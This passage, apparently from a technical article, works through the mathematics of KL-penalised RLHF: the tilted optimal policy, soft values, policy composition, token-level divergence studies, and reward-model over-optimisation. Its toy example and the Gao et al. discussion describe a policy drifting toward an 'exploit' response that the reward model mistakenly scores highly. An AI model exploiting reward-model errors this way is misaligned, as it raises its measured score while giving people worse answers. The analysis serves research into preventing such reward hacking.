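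Preference rewards also combine additively with each other. If a developer adds a politeness score r₁ to an accuracy score r₂ and keeps one KL penalty, the optimal policy reweights each response by the product of exp(r₁/β) and exp(r₂/β), so the log-odds between two responses shift by the sum of the shifts each score would produce alone.

At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a one-point lead in reward adds 50 to the log-odds. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) work out the case of β = 0.001, where the same lead multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits.

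### What does not add: probabilities and averages

Probabilities do not add in this way. Two preference rewards together can raise a response's probability by more than the sum of their separate effects or by less, depending on how likely the response is under the reference policy. Suppose each reward alone would raise the response's log-odds by 2. If the reference policy writes the response 1% of the time, either reward alone raises this to 6.9% and both together raise it to 35.5%, whereas adding the two gains would give 12.9%. If the response starts at 50%, either reward alone raises it to 88.1% and both together raise it to 98.2%, whereas adding the gains would give an impossible 126%.

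With three responses, the effects can even change direction. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good one 9% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. The exploit is a poor response that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The proxy reward, which training optimises, is 0 for the ordinary response, 1 for the good one and 3 for the exploit. The gold reward, which represents what people want, is 0, 1 and −1 respectively.

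At β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.90, 0.09e = 0.245 and 0.01e³ = 0.201. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 1.346, gives the probabilities.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) | Mean combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 0.26 | 0.095 | 0.04 | 0.178 |
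| 1 | 66.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% | 0.63 | 0.033 | 0.33 | 0.297 |
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 11.9% | 72.0% | 2.28 | −0.602 | 2.84 | 0.861 |

As β falls, the log-odds of the good response against the ordinary one rise steadily, by exactly 1/β. The good response's probability rises from 9% to 18% and then drops to 12%, because the exploit takes probability from both responses. Without the exploit, it would reach 42% at β = 0.5. A third response can therefore change how often the other two appear, though it cannot change the odds between them. Mean gold reward rises slightly and then falls well below its starting value, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

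At β = 1, the tilted policy doubles the probability of the good response, which no blend of the policies that the two terms produce alone could do. The penalty alone gives the reference policy, which writes the good response 9% of the time. The preference reward alone gives a policy that always writes the exploit, so blending it in can only lower that 9%. A blend that wrote the exploit 14.9% of the time, as the tilted policy does at β = 1, would write the good response only 7.7% of the time, and its mean gold reward would be −0.07 instead of 0.03. Neither term alone makes the good response more likely than it is under the reference policy, so its gain at moderate β comes entirely from their interaction.

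### Why every response earns the same combined reward

Rearranging the formula for the tilted policy gives

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\beta\log Z$$

The left side is the combined reward for one response, and the right side has the same value for every response. At β = 1 in the example, the ordinary response has a preference reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.297, which is in effect a bonus. The good response has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.703, and the exploit has a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2.703. Subtracting the penalty from the preference reward gives a combined reward of 0.297 for all three.

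At the optimum, the combined reward is the same for every response that the reference policy can produce. If one response had a higher combined reward than another, the policy could improve its average by producing the first more often, which would raise that response's penalty until the difference disappeared. The KL penalty at the optimum therefore differs from the preference reward only by a constant. It is largest for the responses that the reward model scores highest, whether or not they deserve those scores, so the combined reward alone cannot distinguish a good response from one that exploits the reward model.

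This also explains why PPO stops changing the policy. When all responses earn the same total, an accurate value function predicts that total, so every advantage is zero.

A response that has zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its score, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which uses the same kind of objective to model how brains plan, states that the agent must give zero probability to anything its default behaviour rules out. This restriction rules out very little for language models, since they give almost every string some tiny probability.

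### How average behaviour changes with β

For any measurable property f(y) of a response, such as its length or its gold reward, the average under the tilted policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]}$$

In principle, this is the rule needed for predictability in the strong sense, because it uses only the reference policy, the scores and β. A developer could sample responses from the reference policy, score them and reweight them, without any reinforcement learning. But responses that are rare under the reference policy can carry most of the weight. In the three-response example, 100 samples would miss the exploit 37% of the time, and the developer would then predict that the optimal policy never writes it, when at β = 0.5 it makes up 72% of the output.

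The effect of a small change in β has a simpler form. Write η for 1/β, the strength of the tilt, and π_η for the tilted policy at that strength. The derivative of log Z with respect to η is the mean reward under π_η, so

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\log\pi_\eta(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\eta[r]$$

A response gains probability when its score is above the current average and loses it when its score is below. Multiplying both sides by f(y)π_η(y) and summing over responses gives

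$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[f]=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[f(y)\,(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\eta[r])\big]=\text{Cov}_\eta(f,r)$$

The average of any behaviour thus changes at a rate equal to that behaviour's covariance with the preference reward. If longer responses tend to score higher, average length increases as the penalty weakens, even if the people who trained the reward model never meant to reward length. The covariance of the preference reward with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the mean preference reward at the optimum.

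The rule also explains the turning points in the example. The good response has a proxy reward of 1, so its share grows as β falls until the mean proxy reward reaches 1. This happens at β ≈ 0.79, where the share peaks at 19%. Mean gold reward peaks near β = 2.2, where the covariance between gold and proxy reward reaches zero. That covariance is 0.050 under the reference policy and −0.29 at β = 1.

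The covariance must be computed under the current tilted policy, so extrapolating from weak tilts can go wrong. Under the reference policy, the good response is nine times as common as the exploit and dominates the calculation, so the proxy and gold rewards appear to agree. Linear extrapolation from the reference policy gives a mean gold reward of 0.13 at β = 1 and 0.18 at β = 0.5, but the true values are 0.03 and −0.60.

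For weak tilts, one more approximation connects reward to divergence. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the reference policy's responses. By the covariance rule, the mean reward rises by about ησ². The divergence is η times the mean reward minus log Z. To second order in η, log Z is η times the reference policy's mean reward plus η²σ²/2, which leaves a divergence of about η²σ²/2. Eliminating η gives

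$$\text{reward gain}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

The first small departures from the reference policy therefore gain a lot of reward per nat of KL divergence, and each further nat adds less. If scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution, the formula is exact at any β. In the three-response example, σ is 0.407. At β = 10 the formula predicts a gain of 0.0176, and the true gain is 0.0182. At β = 2 it predicts 0.115 against a true gain of 0.139, and at β = 0.5 it predicts 0.97 against 2.16, because the rare exploit makes the distribution of scores far from normal.

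Dymetman shows that among all policies with a given mean proxy reward, the tilted policy has the smallest divergence from the reference, so no policy with the same divergence has a higher mean proxy reward. This result doesn't extend to gold reward, and the example shows how poorly gold reward can track the proxy.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) instead read the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then renormalises to get the posterior. In their reading, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight from the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior.

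In their clearest example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the factor exp(r/β) equals that probability, so the tilted policy is exactly the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. For other values of β, the probability is raised to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.5 the evidence that the text is inoffensive counts twice.

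Under this reading, RLHF is variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior by searching for the nearest distribution one can represent. This follows from Dymetman's rewriting of the objective, in which maximising the combined reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof with β included and notes that the result was already known from work that treats control as inference.

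Korbak and colleagues use the equivalence to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem. Maximising reward without a KL penalty collapses the model onto its highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. Generative distributional control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results by minimising a different divergence from the same kind of target. They conclude that minimising a divergence is what makes RLHF work. But that divergence is from the posterior, which the preference reward has already shaped, so their argument gives no reason to credit the penalty over the reward. It also suggests that the two terms define a single target, and that asking what each contributes separately misdescribes it.

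This reading appeals to some alignment researchers because conditioning a model seems easier to reason about than optimising one. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list both prompting and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as ways to condition a pretrained model, though they are unsure whether their view of models as predictors holds for RLHF.

The comparison with Bayesian updating fits less well at the values of β that developers use. A score gap is already a log odds, so the tilt leaves the reward model's log odds unchanged at β = 1 and multiplies them by fifty at β = 0.02. This is like a Bayesian treating one witness as fifty independent ones. Such a Bayesian would become far too confident, and would be most confident where the witness was badly wrong. Even at β = 1, the evidence in the three-response example favours the exploit over the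 good response by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4.

### Why a real run may not reach the optimum

The derivation lets every response have its own probability, but a network with shared parameters can't adjust these probabilities independently. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent the posterior, and they distinguish between choosing a bad target and approximating a good target badly.

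Training also stops early. Nicolicioiu and colleagues remark that developers rarely train these models to convergence, so the policy usually stays fairly close to its starting point whether or not there is an explicit penalty. They add that the optimisation itself tends to concentrate a policy on fewer responses, even when the optimum would keep the rest. (A small β can produce a narrow optimum too.)

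An experiment by Jia and colleagues shows how much the path of training can affect the result. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, using three combinations of reward gap and β: 5 and 0.001, 2 and 0.001, and 1 and 0.005. The ratios of reward gap to β are 5000, 2000 and 200, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by e⁵⁰⁰⁰, e²⁰⁰⁰ and e²⁰⁰. Even the smallest of these factors, about 7 × 10⁸⁶, would leave practically no incorrect answers on any problem that the reference policy could solve once in a billion attempts. The three optimal policies would therefore have almost identical accuracy, but the runs differed. Those with larger ratios levelled off much earlier, and those with smaller ratios learned more slowly and finished with lower accuracy. These differences must have come from the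 path of training, which the formula for the optimal policy leaves out.

It is not always bad for training to miss the optimal policy. Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of one in a trillion and a reward two points higher than that of a good response with a reference probability of 9%. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would produce the exploit more than two million times as often as the good response. But a run that sampled a million responses from something like the reference policy would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of sampling the exploit, so PPO would almost certainly never reinforce it unless training on other responses happened to make it more likely.

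In experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022, mean reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training. Korbak and colleagues also list this as an observation that their theory does not explain. The small-tilt formula gives the same square-root relationship, so it would account for the observation if a policy in training passed close to the tilted policies for smaller and smaller β, but the derivation does not guarantee that it does.

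### Combining policies instead of retraining

If the optimal policy is additive on the log scale, it should be possible to build new policies by arithmetic on the log-probabilities of old ones. This fails in ordinary reinforcement learning because choosing the best action is a nonlinear operation, so the best policy for the sum of two rewards may resemble neither of the policies that are best for each reward alone.

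Todorov found an exception in control problems with a KL penalty for departing from the agent's default behaviour. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) shows that in these problems, a change of variable can turn the normally nonlinear equation for the best achievable future reward into a linear one. Solutions to a linear equation can be added together, so an optimal controller for a new task can be a mixture of existing controllers, each weighted by how much progress it is making towards its own goal and how compatible that goal is with the new task.

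The same thing happens with whole responses. Let π₁ and π₂ be the tilted policies for rewards r₁ and r₂, with normalisers Z₁ and Z₂. If the new reward satisfies exp(r/β) = w₁ exp(r₁/β) + w₂ exp(r₂/β) for some positive weights w₁ and w₂, then

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{w_1Z_1\,\pi_1(y)+w_2Z_2\,\pi_2(y)}{w_1Z_1+w_2Z_2}$$

A plain mixture of π₁ and π₂ can be optimal for a reward that is high when either r₁ or r₂ is high. For the sum of the rewards, which favours responses that do well on both, the optimal policy π*(y) is proportional to the product π₁(y)π₂(y) divided by π_ref(y). The division is needed because π₁ and π₂ each include the reference policy as a factor, so their product counts it twice.

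Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) draw the same distinction in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, and argue that robots more often need to satisfy both goals than one or the other. Their agents receive an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. For each task, they trained a function to predict future reward and entropy after each action, then combined tasks by averaging the predictions. Over many steps, the average overestimates how well the agent can do both tasks, because each prediction is calculated as if the agent will pursue only that task afterwards. They prove an upper bound on this overestimate that adds up the divergence between the two policies in later states, so policies combine well if they are similar or if they spread probability over many actions.

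In a simulated task of pushing a cylinder to one of three points, their combined policies missed by 0.09 to 0.15 units on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the joint goal. They also combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle on a real robot arm. The stacking policy alone hit the obstacle every time and succeeded in 30% of trials, and the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The combined policy succeeded every time without a collision. Each policy had only ten trials, but the separate policies' success rates gave little reason to expect this result.

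For language models, the most useful combination involves the reference policy and one trained policy. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that if π_β is the optimum at one penalty strength, the optimum at strength β/w is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-w}\,\pi_\beta(y)^{w}$$

This is a weighted average of log-probabilities, whereas a plain mixture averages probabilities. In the three-response example, squaring the probabilities at β = 1, dividing by the reference probabilities and renormalising gives the row for β = 0.5: 16.1%, 11.9% and 72.0%. The calculation uses no reward scores, because the trained policy already contains them.

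No one can renormalise over all possible texts, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time. At each step they average the two models' logits, the numbers a model turns into next-token probabilities, with weights 1 − w and w. This only approximates the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy begins with "Yes" or "No" equally often. "Yes" leads to two equally likely endings that score 2 and 0, and "No" always leads to a score of 1.43. At β = 1 the tilted policy also begins with "Yes" about half the time, so averaging the two models' logits for the first token also gives about half, whatever the weights. The true optimum at β = 0.5 begins with "Yes" 61% of the time, because a stronger tilt gives more weight to the ending that scores 2. Computing the exact probability requires the soft value, a kind of average over everything that could follow a token.

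The approximation nevertheless did well in tests. Liu and colleagues trained a small summarisation model at β = 0.1 with a reward for keeping summaries within a set range of lengths, and the logit mixtures matched retrained models in reward and length distribution. They then trained a larger model on preferences over summaries of Reddit posts and used mixtures to imitate values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01. On 1,000 test posts, with another language model as judge, the mixtures' win rates stayed close to those of models retrained at each β. Results were less favourable on a second measure, how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred than to the alternative. On this measure, the gap between mixtures and retrained models widened when w rose above 1, where the mixture extrapolates beyond the trained model.

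Extrapolating too far also made the text worse. In one task, the model had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without inventing new ones. It invented more at low w and much less at w = 2, but at w = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and became less coherent.

Running two models at once roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to imitate the mixture.

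These methods treat the trained policy as an exact optimum, which it seldom is. *PoEM* (2026) relaxes this assumption in a method that uses existing policies to predict the outcome of training on a new reward. When the new reward is a weighted sum of earlier ones, it multiplies the earlier policies together much as the exact formula does. But it treats each policy's log ratio to the reference as the reward the policy actually learned, which may differ from the one its developers intended. If a run on politeness stopped halfway, the prediction includes only the politeness learned by then. The exact theory no longer guarantees the prediction, because a joint run might stop short of its optimum at a different point from either of the separate runs.

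## How a reward paid at the end changes individual tokens

The reward model scores only complete responses, but the policy generates them one token at a time. For the tilted policy to produce more high-scoring responses, some early token probabilities usually have to change. How much each one changes depends on a forecast of the final score from the text so far. With a KL penalty, the right forecast differs from the ordinary average.

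### Soft value

Let s be a partial response. Its soft value is

$$V(s)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,s)}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy would complete s. A complete response has nothing left to average over, so its soft value is its preference reward. Before the first token, the soft value is β log Z. When β is very large, V(s) is close to the mean score of the completions, and when β is very small, it is close to the best score that the reference policy could still reach. In between it lies above the mean, because the exponential gives extra weight to high scores.

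The probability that the tilted policy begins a response with s is the sum of its probabilities for all responses that begin that way:

$$\pi^*(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{y\text{ begins with }s}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{V(s)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Writing the same expression for s followed by a token a, and dividing it by this one, gives the probability of that token:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(sa)-V(s)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=V(sa)-V(s)$$

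At the optimum, β times a token's log ratio equals the change in soft value it causes. A token that doesn't change the soft value keeps its reference probability. Over a whole response, the intermediate soft values cancel, so the changes sum to V(y) − V(start), which is r(y) minus the constant β log Z.

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same equation from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the value of the next. The paper studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the score of a response and fits that score to people's choices. The original derivation of DPO was for whole responses, and this paper shows that the score also has a meaning for each token.

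Soft values can be computed backwards from the end of the response, because V(s) is β times the log of the average of exp(V(sa)/β), where the next token a is drawn from the reference policy. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this recursion in an imitation learning algorithm, with estimates learned from data in place of the true values. Exact calculation is impractical for a language model, which has far too many possible continuations, but feasible in a toy example.

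### A token that earns nothing itself

Suppose every response has two tokens. The reference policy starts with *a* 90% of the time and *b* 10% of the time. A good ending follows *a* with probability 0.1 and *b* with probability 0.8. A good ending scores 1, a bad one scores 0, and β is 0.5.

The factor exp(r/β) is e² ≈ 7.389 for a good ending and 1 for a bad one. After a, its average is 0.1 × 7.389 + 0.9 = 1.639, so the soft value is 0.5 ln 1.639 = 0.247. After b, the average is 6.111 and the soft value is 0.905. At the start, the average is 0.9 × 1.639 + 0.1 × 6.111 = 2.086 and the soft value is 0.368.

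| Response | Reference probability | β × log ratio, first token | β × log ratio, second token | Sum | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, good | 9% | −0.121 | +0.753 | 0.632 | 31.9% |
| a, bad | 81% | −0.121 | −0.247 | −0.368 | 38.8% |
| b, good | 8% | +0.537 | +0.095 | 0.632 | 28.3% |
| b, bad | 2% | +0.537 | −0.905 | −0.368 | 1.0% |

Each sum is the preference reward minus 0.368. The reward model assigns no reward to b, yet the optimal policy produces it 29% of the time instead of 10%, and good endings rise from 17% to 60%.

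Neither term accounts for the 29% by itself. With the penalty alone, b stays at 10%. With the preference reward alone, no particular share of b is optimal, because a policy free to leave the reference could write the good ending every time after either token. The token b has an advantage only because the penalty applies to departures from the reference, and a good ending requires a smaller departure after b than after a. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal share of b approaches 47%, which is its share of the reference policy's good responses (8 in every 17). A real run without a penalty would probably raise b at first, since responses with b succeed more often at the start of training, but b's final share would depend on the path training took.

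### Does a penalty at every token make the policy short-sighted?

The KL penalty applies at every token, while the preference reward arrives only at the end. In the example, a policy that maximised only the current token's reward would therefore never change its first token, because the only reward there is the penalty. It would still improve the ending, reaching a good one 50% of the time with an average combined reward of 0.313. The optimal policy maximises the combined reward over the whole sequence, so it also changes its first token. This change incurs an average penalty of 0.072, but it leads to good endings 60% of the time and raises the average combined reward to 0.368.

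A token's return includes all the KL penalties that come after it, so choosing tokens well requires planning for the penalty as much as for the reward. Under the optimal policy, the soft value of a partial response is the expected preference reward minus the expected remaining penalty. After b, the expected reward is 0.967 and the expected remaining penalty is 0.062. After a, they are 0.451 and 0.204. The soft value is therefore 0.658 higher after b. Higher reward accounts for 0.516 of this incentive to write b, and lower remaining penalty accounts for the other 0.142, which is more than a fifth.

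A token-level penalty in the loss leaves out this saving. The policy would then settle at 24% b instead of 29%, given the usual direction of the divergence. An inaccurate value function combined with λ below 1 can also make a run short-sighted. These faults come from the estimate, as the combined reward itself has no bias towards the near future when the discount factor is 1.

An early departure can also raise the reward substantially for a small KL penalty. An unusual token is penalised once, but it stays in the context and influences everything the model writes afterwards. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain opening once in 100 responses, and those responses score two points higher than its others. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy uses this opening 36% of the time and follows the reference exactly from there on, so the penalty falls only on the opening, even in a 500-token response.

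### Why the penalty is not reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, adding small rewards along the way to a distant one is called reward shaping. It often speeds up learning, but poorly chosen rewards can lead the agent to collect them and neglect the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of shaping that never changes which policy is optimal, whereas other forms may. The designer picks a function Φ of the situation, called a potential, and, when there is no discounting, adds Φ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward at every step.

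In text, only one sequence of tokens leads to any given partial response, so any fixed set of token rewards can be written as differences in a potential Φ, the running total of those rewards. The restriction comes from requiring Φ to have the same value, normally zero, at every end point. The added rewards then sum to −Φ(start) for every response. For example, a bonus of 0.3 for writing b would be harmless if the next token always carried a penalty of 0.3.

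The KL penalty does not meet this condition. Its total generally differs from one response to another, and unlike a shaping reward, it changes as the policy trains. It also changes which policy is optimal. In the two-token example, any policy that is optimal for the preference reward alone always reaches a good ending, but with the penalty added, the optimal policy reaches one 60% of the time.

Shaping does appear once the policy has reached the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues count the preference reward as paid on the last token and set the soft value after it to zero. With R_t as the preference reward at token t, which is zero until the end, the equation becomes

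$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=R_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The right side is the preference reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the soft value. At the optimum, the penalty is therefore a shaped version of the preference reward that distributes the final score among the tokens that made that score more or less likely. Subtracting the penalty from the preference reward leaves only the shaping term with its sign reversed, which explains at the token level why all responses end up with the same combined reward.

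In principle, one could use a trained policy's log ratios to see which tokens contributed to the score. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained by DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The log ratios changed mainly at the erroneous tokens, even though the training data compared only whole summaries. The demonstration is qualitative and rests on a few examples.

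### Where in a response trained models change

The theory predicts large log ratios wherever a token changes the soft value a lot, at any position in the response. In the two-token example, the average divergence is 0.144 nats at the first token and 0.325 at the second. If the first token almost determined the ending, with a good ending 99% of the time after b and 1% after a, the averages would be 0.373 and 0.046. We should therefore expect divergence to be concentrated early when the opening of a response largely determines its score.

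Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO to its supervised reference on 1,000 instructions. They estimated the KL divergence at each position by sampling 1,000 possible next tokens, and found that it was high over the first tokens and then fell sharply. They got a better trade-off between reward and divergence when the DPO model generated only the first part of a response and the reference model generated the rest than when they mixed the two models' log-probabilities throughout.

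One possible reason is that much of what distinguished the preferred responses in their training data was visible by the halfway point. A reward model trained on responses cut to 40% of their length was 76.4% accurate on the RewardBench test, compared with 75.9% for one trained on full responses and 69.9% for one trained on only the first quarter. Although cutting responses to 40% barely changed overall accuracy, it raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 70% to 81% and lowered it on ordinary chat from 81% to 70%.

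A rival explanation for why training mainly changes the first few tokens of a refusal requires neither a reward nor an optimum. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of how models learn to refuse harmful requests, considers the gradient at the start of supervised fine-tuning or DPO. A base model already tends to continue a refusal after its opening words, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient. The soft value would also change little at those tokens, so both explanations predict the same pattern here. The rival explanation also covers supervised fine-tuning, so finding this pattern in a DPO model is weak evidence that the model has come near the tilted policy.

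The pattern is not universal either. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about whether a request is safe before answering it. The KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts, but stayed very low on general prompts. This is consistent with a reward that depends on the reasoning as well as the first words, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward from the rest of the method.

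### How many tokens change, and which

With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, if the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, the optimal policy makes each correct response at most 1/p times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however weak the KL penalty. For p = 1%, the log-probability of a correct response can rise by at most 4.6 nats, which averages 0.0046 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. This limit applies only to the whole response, so the change could be spread across many tokens or concentrated in a few.

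*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) measured how reinforcement learning on mathematics changed the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B. It compared two trained models with the base model at every position in the trained models' answers to AIME problems. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clip and no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

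The DAPO result is hard to explain by the KL penalty, because DAPO trains without one. Every policy that always answers correctly is then optimal, including policies that write quite differently from the base model, yet training left most positions almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, so this isn't a general effect of fine-tuning. The clip does seem to matter, since training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data changed fewer positions with an upper clip of 20% than with one of 28%.

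Divergence was highest on average at the beginning of a response, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied a great deal. The probabilities of numerals and operators mostly stayed the same, while those of function words and words that direct the reasoning changed more often. But the word alone predicted divergence poorly, since "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions even though most of its occurrences had low divergence. This fits the theory, in which a token's log ratio depends on how the token changes the likely final reward, given the text before it.

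To test whether the changed tokens mattered, the team swapped tokens between the two models during generation, but only where the divergence exceeded a threshold. The results on AIME 2024 were as follows.

| Training | Swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
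| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained model's text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping tokens wherever two models disagree would be expected to turn one into something like the other, so the more informative result is how few swaps it took. Accuracy also changed gradually as the number of allowed swaps increased, so the gains came from many swaps with small effects rather than from one decisive token.

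At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. A modest tilt would have this effect because it multiplies existing probabilities. But *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied the same threshold to RLRT, a method that reverses a teacher model's signal to encourage exploration, and found that tokens with a base-model probability below 0.1% became the most likely choice more than ten times as often as under the methods it was compared with. For a reward of 1 or 0, the tilted policy could raise a token from 0.1% to 50% only where the reference policy's chance of success was 0.2% or less.

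### When the penalty holds back a decisive token

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a task small enough to show which tokens determine the outcome. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to extend it to longer numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Most failures began when the model treated the number as shorter instead of copying the extra digit, and a wrong token at that point always led to a wrong answer.

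The model was also less certain on the critical tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues measured certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means all tokens are equally likely and 1 means only one is possible. Certainty on the critical tokens was lower than the average on the other tokens by 0.33 for N = 3, 0.21 for N = 5 and 0.13 for N = 7.

Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied each token's penalty by the pretrained model's certainty raised to a high power (150 in the main experiment). A token with certainty 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, one with 0.99 keeps 22%, and one with 0.9 keeps almost none. Starting from N = 7 and training on eight-digit numbers, the model with the weighted penalty clearly outperformed the one with the standard penalty. Its probabilities of writing two critical tokens correctly rose and stayed high. Under the standard penalty, these probabilities often fell back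 to their starting values, which Vassoyan and colleagues attribute to the penalty.

The theory suggests that they are right. The penalty coefficient β was 5, and the reward was at most 1. If the code left both on their original scale, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by only e^0.2, or about 1.22. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 69% of additions with an eight-digit number and another of varying length, so the optimal policy under the standard penalty would have solved only about 73%. A much smaller β might have helped too, but it would also have loosened the penalty on every other token.

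The advantage of weighting was less clear in a second experiment with nine random seeds. Powers from 10 to 500 gave slightly better results than the standard penalty, with wide error margins, and performance collapsed at a power of 10,000. The method also depends on the decisive tokens being uncertain, as they were in the addition task. In the AIME experiments, DAPO changed many tokens that the base model had been confident about, and a penalty weighted by certainty would resist those changes most.

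## Reward-model over-optimisation with and without the penalty

The main reason developers give for the KL penalty is that it reduces over-optimisation. They could also limit the divergence by early stopping, which halts training once the policy has moved a chosen distance from the reference. If both methods led to the same policy, the penalty would only determine where training ends. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the two methods using the GPT-3 models of the time, and the result depends on which reward is considered.

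### The 2022 experiment and its curves

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because it takes many labels at many points in training. Gao and his co-authors instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

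They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in every experiment but one. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A formula gives the divergence of best-of-n from the original policy:

$$\text{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats. Picking the best of 60,000 gives 11.002 − 1.000 = 10.00 nats, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

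Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward, measured as a gain over the initial policy, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. In both formulas, a sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. To find the peak of the PPO curve, set its derivative to zero:

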